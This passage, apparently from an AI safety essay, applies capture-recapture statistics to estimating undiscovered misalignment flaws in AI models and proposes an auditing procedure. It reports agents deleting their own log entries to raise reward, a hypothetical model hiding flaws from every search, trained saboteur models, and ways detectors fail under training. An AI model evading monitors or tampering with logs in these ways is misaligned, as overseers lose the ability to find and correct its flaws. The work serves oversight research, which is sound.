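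To estimate how many flaws are in the new group, the developers need another search that can find the same kind of flaw. If a second team used a different method and also had a one-in-four chance of finding each of the 36 flaws, the two teams would find nine each and have about two in common, which gives an estimate of about 40. The estimate would be 81 if they had one flaw in common and 27 if they had three. It would still leave out any flaws that neither team could find.

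### Whether the method works on AI systems at all

*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues by analogy with software that repeated rounds of alignment training and red-teaming cannot give a dependable guarantee. A program with only 30 two-way branches can have over a billion paths, so testers try a small sample. To infer the program's reliability from that sample, they must assume something about how errors are distributed over the untested paths. Inferring a model's reliability from a sample of its responses requires the same kind of assumption.

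This rules out a guarantee, but an estimate can still be useful if its assumptions roughly hold. The closest test so far, Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), counted actions instead of flaws. Logs of what AI agents do often lose entries, and Theodoro used the overlap between several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them. In the main experiment, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro shut down and restarted the services that collect the logs. A separate, complete ledger supplied the true count.

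Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average about 7% of them did not appear in any log. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs, and the typical error was about four actions. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting them all as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.

Capture-recapture can therefore work well on the behaviour of AI systems. But Theodoro also found that when the method's conditions fail, the estimate can be badly wrong and still look normal, so developers have to check those conditions by examining how they search.

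### Telling flaws apart

Every count depends on knowing when two reports describe the same thing. Software could label each action by Theodoro's agents with an exact identifier, and matching on those identifiers gave intervals that contained the true count in about 95% of simulations in both environments. When Theodoro matched log entries by what the action did, different actions with the same effect looked like one action, and coverage fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other.

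Misaligned dispositions have no identifiers, so it can be unclear whether two findings are the same flaw. In the first round of the example, overlooking 4 of the 16 matches would raise the estimated number of remaining flaws from 16 to 33. Wrongly merging four pairs of separate flaws would lower it to 7.

Software inspectors make both mistakes too, but programmers can often tell whether two failures have the same cause by checking whether one code change fixes both. The equivalent test for a model would be to train against one flaw and see whether the other disappears. That takes a training run, and the result is ambiguous because the training may also have affected a separate flaw. An alternative that avoids the training run is to calculate the estimate with both strict and loose matching and publish the range, which here would be 7 to 33.

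### A set of flaws that stays the same

Suppose self-report covers one version of the model, retraining then replaces 16 of the 64 findable flaws with 16 new ones, and the audit covers the retrained version. Each channel still finds 32 flaws, but they now have only 12 in common. The estimate rises from 64 to 85, although the number of findable flaws has not changed.

Software teams also break this assumption when they compare lists from different versions, but their error is usually smaller because a repair changes a few lines and leaves most of the old defects in place. Retraining can change all of a model's weights at once. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples broke a model's alignment and even harmless examples weakened it.

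The remedy is to run every search on the same frozen version and start again after each round of training. Freezing the weights is not enough for some systems. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal imagine an agent whose long-term memory gradually changes its values while it works. Developers would have to freeze a copy of that agent's memory too, and their results would apply only to agents with similar memories.

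### Channels that miss the same flaws

The 36 unfindable flaws make the two channels dependent, like the earlier reviewers who tended to find the same easy defects. If each channel finds a share p of all N flaws, and ρ is the correlation between what they find, the earlier formula for dependent reviewers becomes

N / (1 + ρ(1 − p)/p).

In the example, p is 0.32 and ρ is about 0.26, which brings the estimate down from 100 to 64.

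AI models that check the same material often make mistakes that are this highly correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge factual claims from the internal activity of 15 downloadable models. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' mistakes averaged 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

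The table applies these correlations to a model with 100 flaws.

| Correlation | Estimate if each channel finds 32% | Estimate if each channel finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.26 | 64 | 94 |
| 0.36 | 57 | 92 |
| 0.39 | 55 | 91 |

Finding more flaws helps much more than switching to a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type of probe, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Using probes instead of the models' own answers cut the share that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate, as their mistakes were no more independent. Two probes disagreed on only about two fifths of the better one's mistakes.

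Adding more checkers soon stops helping if their errors are correlated. With the correction Kaur applies to families of similar prompts, Kohli's nine models count as about 2.2 independent ones, and any number of models with the same correlation would count as at most 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent models would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

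Stronger models could make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The more accurate the models, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. None of these experiments involved searching for misalignment, where the correlations may be higher or lower.

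Human inspectors also share blind spots. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that averaging scores does not remove an error common to all the checkers, and that identifying the error requires an outside reference or further assumptions.

In Theodoro's experiment, the outside reference was a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the session. The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs with this record but in 10 without it, because the remaining logs had lost entries in the same outages.

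### Allowing for dependence

Developers can also calculate the estimate under a stated amount of dependence. The odds ratio Γ compares the odds that the audit finds a flaw that self-report has found with the odds that it finds one self-report has missed. If the channels are independent, Γ is 1. For other values, the number of flaws that both channels missed is

Γ × (found only by self-report) × (found only by the audit) / (found by both).

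In the first round, this gives an estimate of 16Γ missed flaws. A developer who allows any Γ from 1 to 4 would report between 16 and 64, a range that includes the true figure of 52. Theodoro tried ranges of this kind after seeing the main results. With Γ from 1 to 1.5, the interval contained the true count in 271 of the 277 runs.

But in the model with 100 flaws, the same range would soon stop working, because each round removes flaws that both channels can find and leaves those that neither can find.

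| Round | Missed flaws if Γ = 1 | Actually missed | Γ needed for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 52 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 37 | 37 |

A developer who somehow confirmed in the first round that Γ was below 4 would still report at most four missed flaws in the third. The allowance for dependence therefore has to grow with every round, and the developer cannot tell from the counts by how much.

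### Weaknesses that fixes share

Changing the training method from round to round would do little to reach the remaining flaws if the methods share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, judged which of seven general conditions could cause each of seven alignment techniques to fail. They judged that five of the conditions, including a model learning to deceive early in training, could do so for training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. A flaw that survives one of these three techniques may therefore well survive the others.

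Two other techniques complement each other better. Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, might expose a deceptive model but would fail if the debaters colluded. Adjusting a model's internal activity has roughly the opposite strengths. Both would fail if the model generalised dangerously from its training, as would every technique on the list except one. These are Dung and Mai's judgements, which they call exploratory, and nobody has yet measured how often the techniques fail together.

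### Constant effort and constant use

Suppose the developers have less time in the second round, so each channel finds only a quarter of the 16 remaining findable flaws. Each finds four, with one in common, for a total of seven. Capture-recapture still correctly estimates that there were 16 findable flaws, because both channels examined the same version. A reliability growth model does not account for the weaker search. The Goel-Okumoto formula, applied to 48 finds and then seven, estimates that about one findable flaw remains, when there are actually nine.

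Software testers often violate this assumption, and the Firefox record shows how large the resulting error can be. AI developers can record their effort, for example by counting audit conversations, and forecast the number of problems found per conversation instead of per round. This does not correct for a better auditor or a new tool. When the tools change, developers should also run the old ones on the new version to keep one comparable series.

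Changes in how a model is used are harder to handle because a flaw may appear only in one kind of work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic. On coding tasks from ordinary users, two of the three committed clear sabotage less than 1% of the time. Auditors who tested only that kind of work would have struggled to distinguish those two from harmless models.

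### Detection that does not respond to fixing

In ordinary software, repairing one defect rarely makes an unrelated one harder to find.

Clymer and colleagues argue that correcting a model may also make the detector less reliable. In a small simulation, they trained a model to score well on an imperfect measure of its alignment. Each time the detector reported a problem, training made the model slightly more aligned and the detector slightly less reliable.

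In another simulation, 10,000 agents could drift into misalignment. At each step, developers replaced only the misaligned agents they could detect. The aligned share kept falling, but more and more slowly, because the agents that drifted quickly were the most likely to be caught and replaced.

The empirical evidence is mixed. Clymer and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against lie detectors made the detectors less effective, but also note that models with little alignment training have not generally become misaligned. They think it is probably false that current systems inevitably drift.

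The size of the error depends on how the fix affects detection. If all the remaining flaws become equally harder to find, capture-recapture still works, as it did when the developers had less time. If a fix hides some flaws from both channels, the method underestimates how many remain. Suppose the first round of fixes hides 8 of the 16 findable flaws that remain. In the second round, each channel finds four flaws, with two in common. The method then estimates that two flaws remain, but ten of the original 64 do. The remedy is again a channel kept out of training.

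### A model that avoids detection

Software doesn't evade its testers unless it is malicious, but AI agents sometimes interfere with the evidence. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and also without being asked when deleting them raised their reward.

If a model with 64 findable flaws recognises both searches and hides the same 32 flaws from them, each search finds 16, with eight in common. The estimate is therefore 32, and the lists overlap exactly as much as they would if the model had only 32 findable flaws and hid none.

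Theodoro told agents how the method counted their actions and asked them to make the count too low. No agent found a new way around the logs, but this was a weak test because each agent had only one session and wasn't told where the weakness was. The agents could already run many actions through a single script. In simulations where all of a script's log entries were lost together, the method's interval contained the true count 61% of the time for one model and 34% for another, compared with 94% when entries were lost one at a time.

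Statistics alone cannot correct for a model hiding its flaws. Developers can use evidence that the model has less control over, such as the files it changed or its internal activity, and test the model on conversations that look like real use. An estimate still gives no information about any flaw that the model can hide from all of these checks.

### A procedure and its costs

A developer could avoid some of these errors by following five steps in each round. The results would support a more modest claim than an estimate of the total number of defects.

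The developer first freezes the version, including any memory, until every channel has examined it. This delays both the fixes and the release, and the work starts again after each retraining. The examination itself can take little work. For their audit, Treutlein and colleagues generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 instructions, and a researcher then spent up to two hours examining five models. A careful search for hidden flaws would take much longer.

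The developers should keep one channel out of training, such as the analysis of internal activity in the example. They may use it to reject a version, but they should neither keep training the model until the analysis finds nothing nor choose among many versions by its score. As a result, they may know about nine flaws but be unable to fix them in the most direct way, by training on the findings. If they do train on them, they need a new held-out channel for the next round, and channels that find different kinds of flaws are scarce.

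Next, the developer plants known flaws in copies of the model and gives them to the auditors together with unaltered copies. Treutlein and colleagues did this with the three saboteurs and two harmless models. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly, but the auditor alone flagged only one saboteur. It had detected the sabotage in individual conversations but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them.

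Three successes out of three are consistent with a detection probability as low as 29%. The auditors would have to find 17 planted flaws out of 17 to show, by the same standard, that the probability is at least 80%. Sheshadri and colleagues used either 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents for each behaviour they planted. Planting 17 flaws using conversations would take about 100,000 of them, as well as the training runs.

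Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to conceal anything, so their result is weak evidence about better-hidden flaws. But developers can also use planted flaws to check whether two channels tend to miss the same ones, and choose a minimum value for Γ based on the result.

Searchers also need to record flaws that they suspect are already known, and the auditors should not see the list from self-report. In the first round of the example, half of the audit's 32 finds were already on that list. A company that pays auditors only for new flaws would lose this overlap, which the estimate depends on. Keeping the original conversations as well as the auditors' summaries lets other people check the matches later.

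Finally, the developers report a lower bound or a rate. After three rounds and the internal analysis, the developers in the example know of nine flaws, and the overlap between the other channels suggests one more. They could report that at least about ten remain and that they cannot give an upper limit. The true number is 37. The bound is reliable only if the channels do not specialise, so the developers should publish each channel's list of flaws with it.

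Gorbett and colleagues offer a lower bound on the mistakes that AI models share when several of them do the checking. Developers ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether one number is larger than another and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they have made a mistake in common, which developers can detect without knowing the right answer.

Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The check reveals the six but not the other four, in which the models consistently agree on the wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues prove that without the right answers, nobody can rule out that every claim the models agree on is false. Running the check takes little effort, but the developers have to write pairs in which exactly one claim is true, which is difficult for questions about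 a model's motives.

The developer can estimate a rate by applying the Good-Turing method to a random sample of realistic conversations with the frozen version. The main drawback is that people or monitors have to review a new sample for each version and record every repeat.
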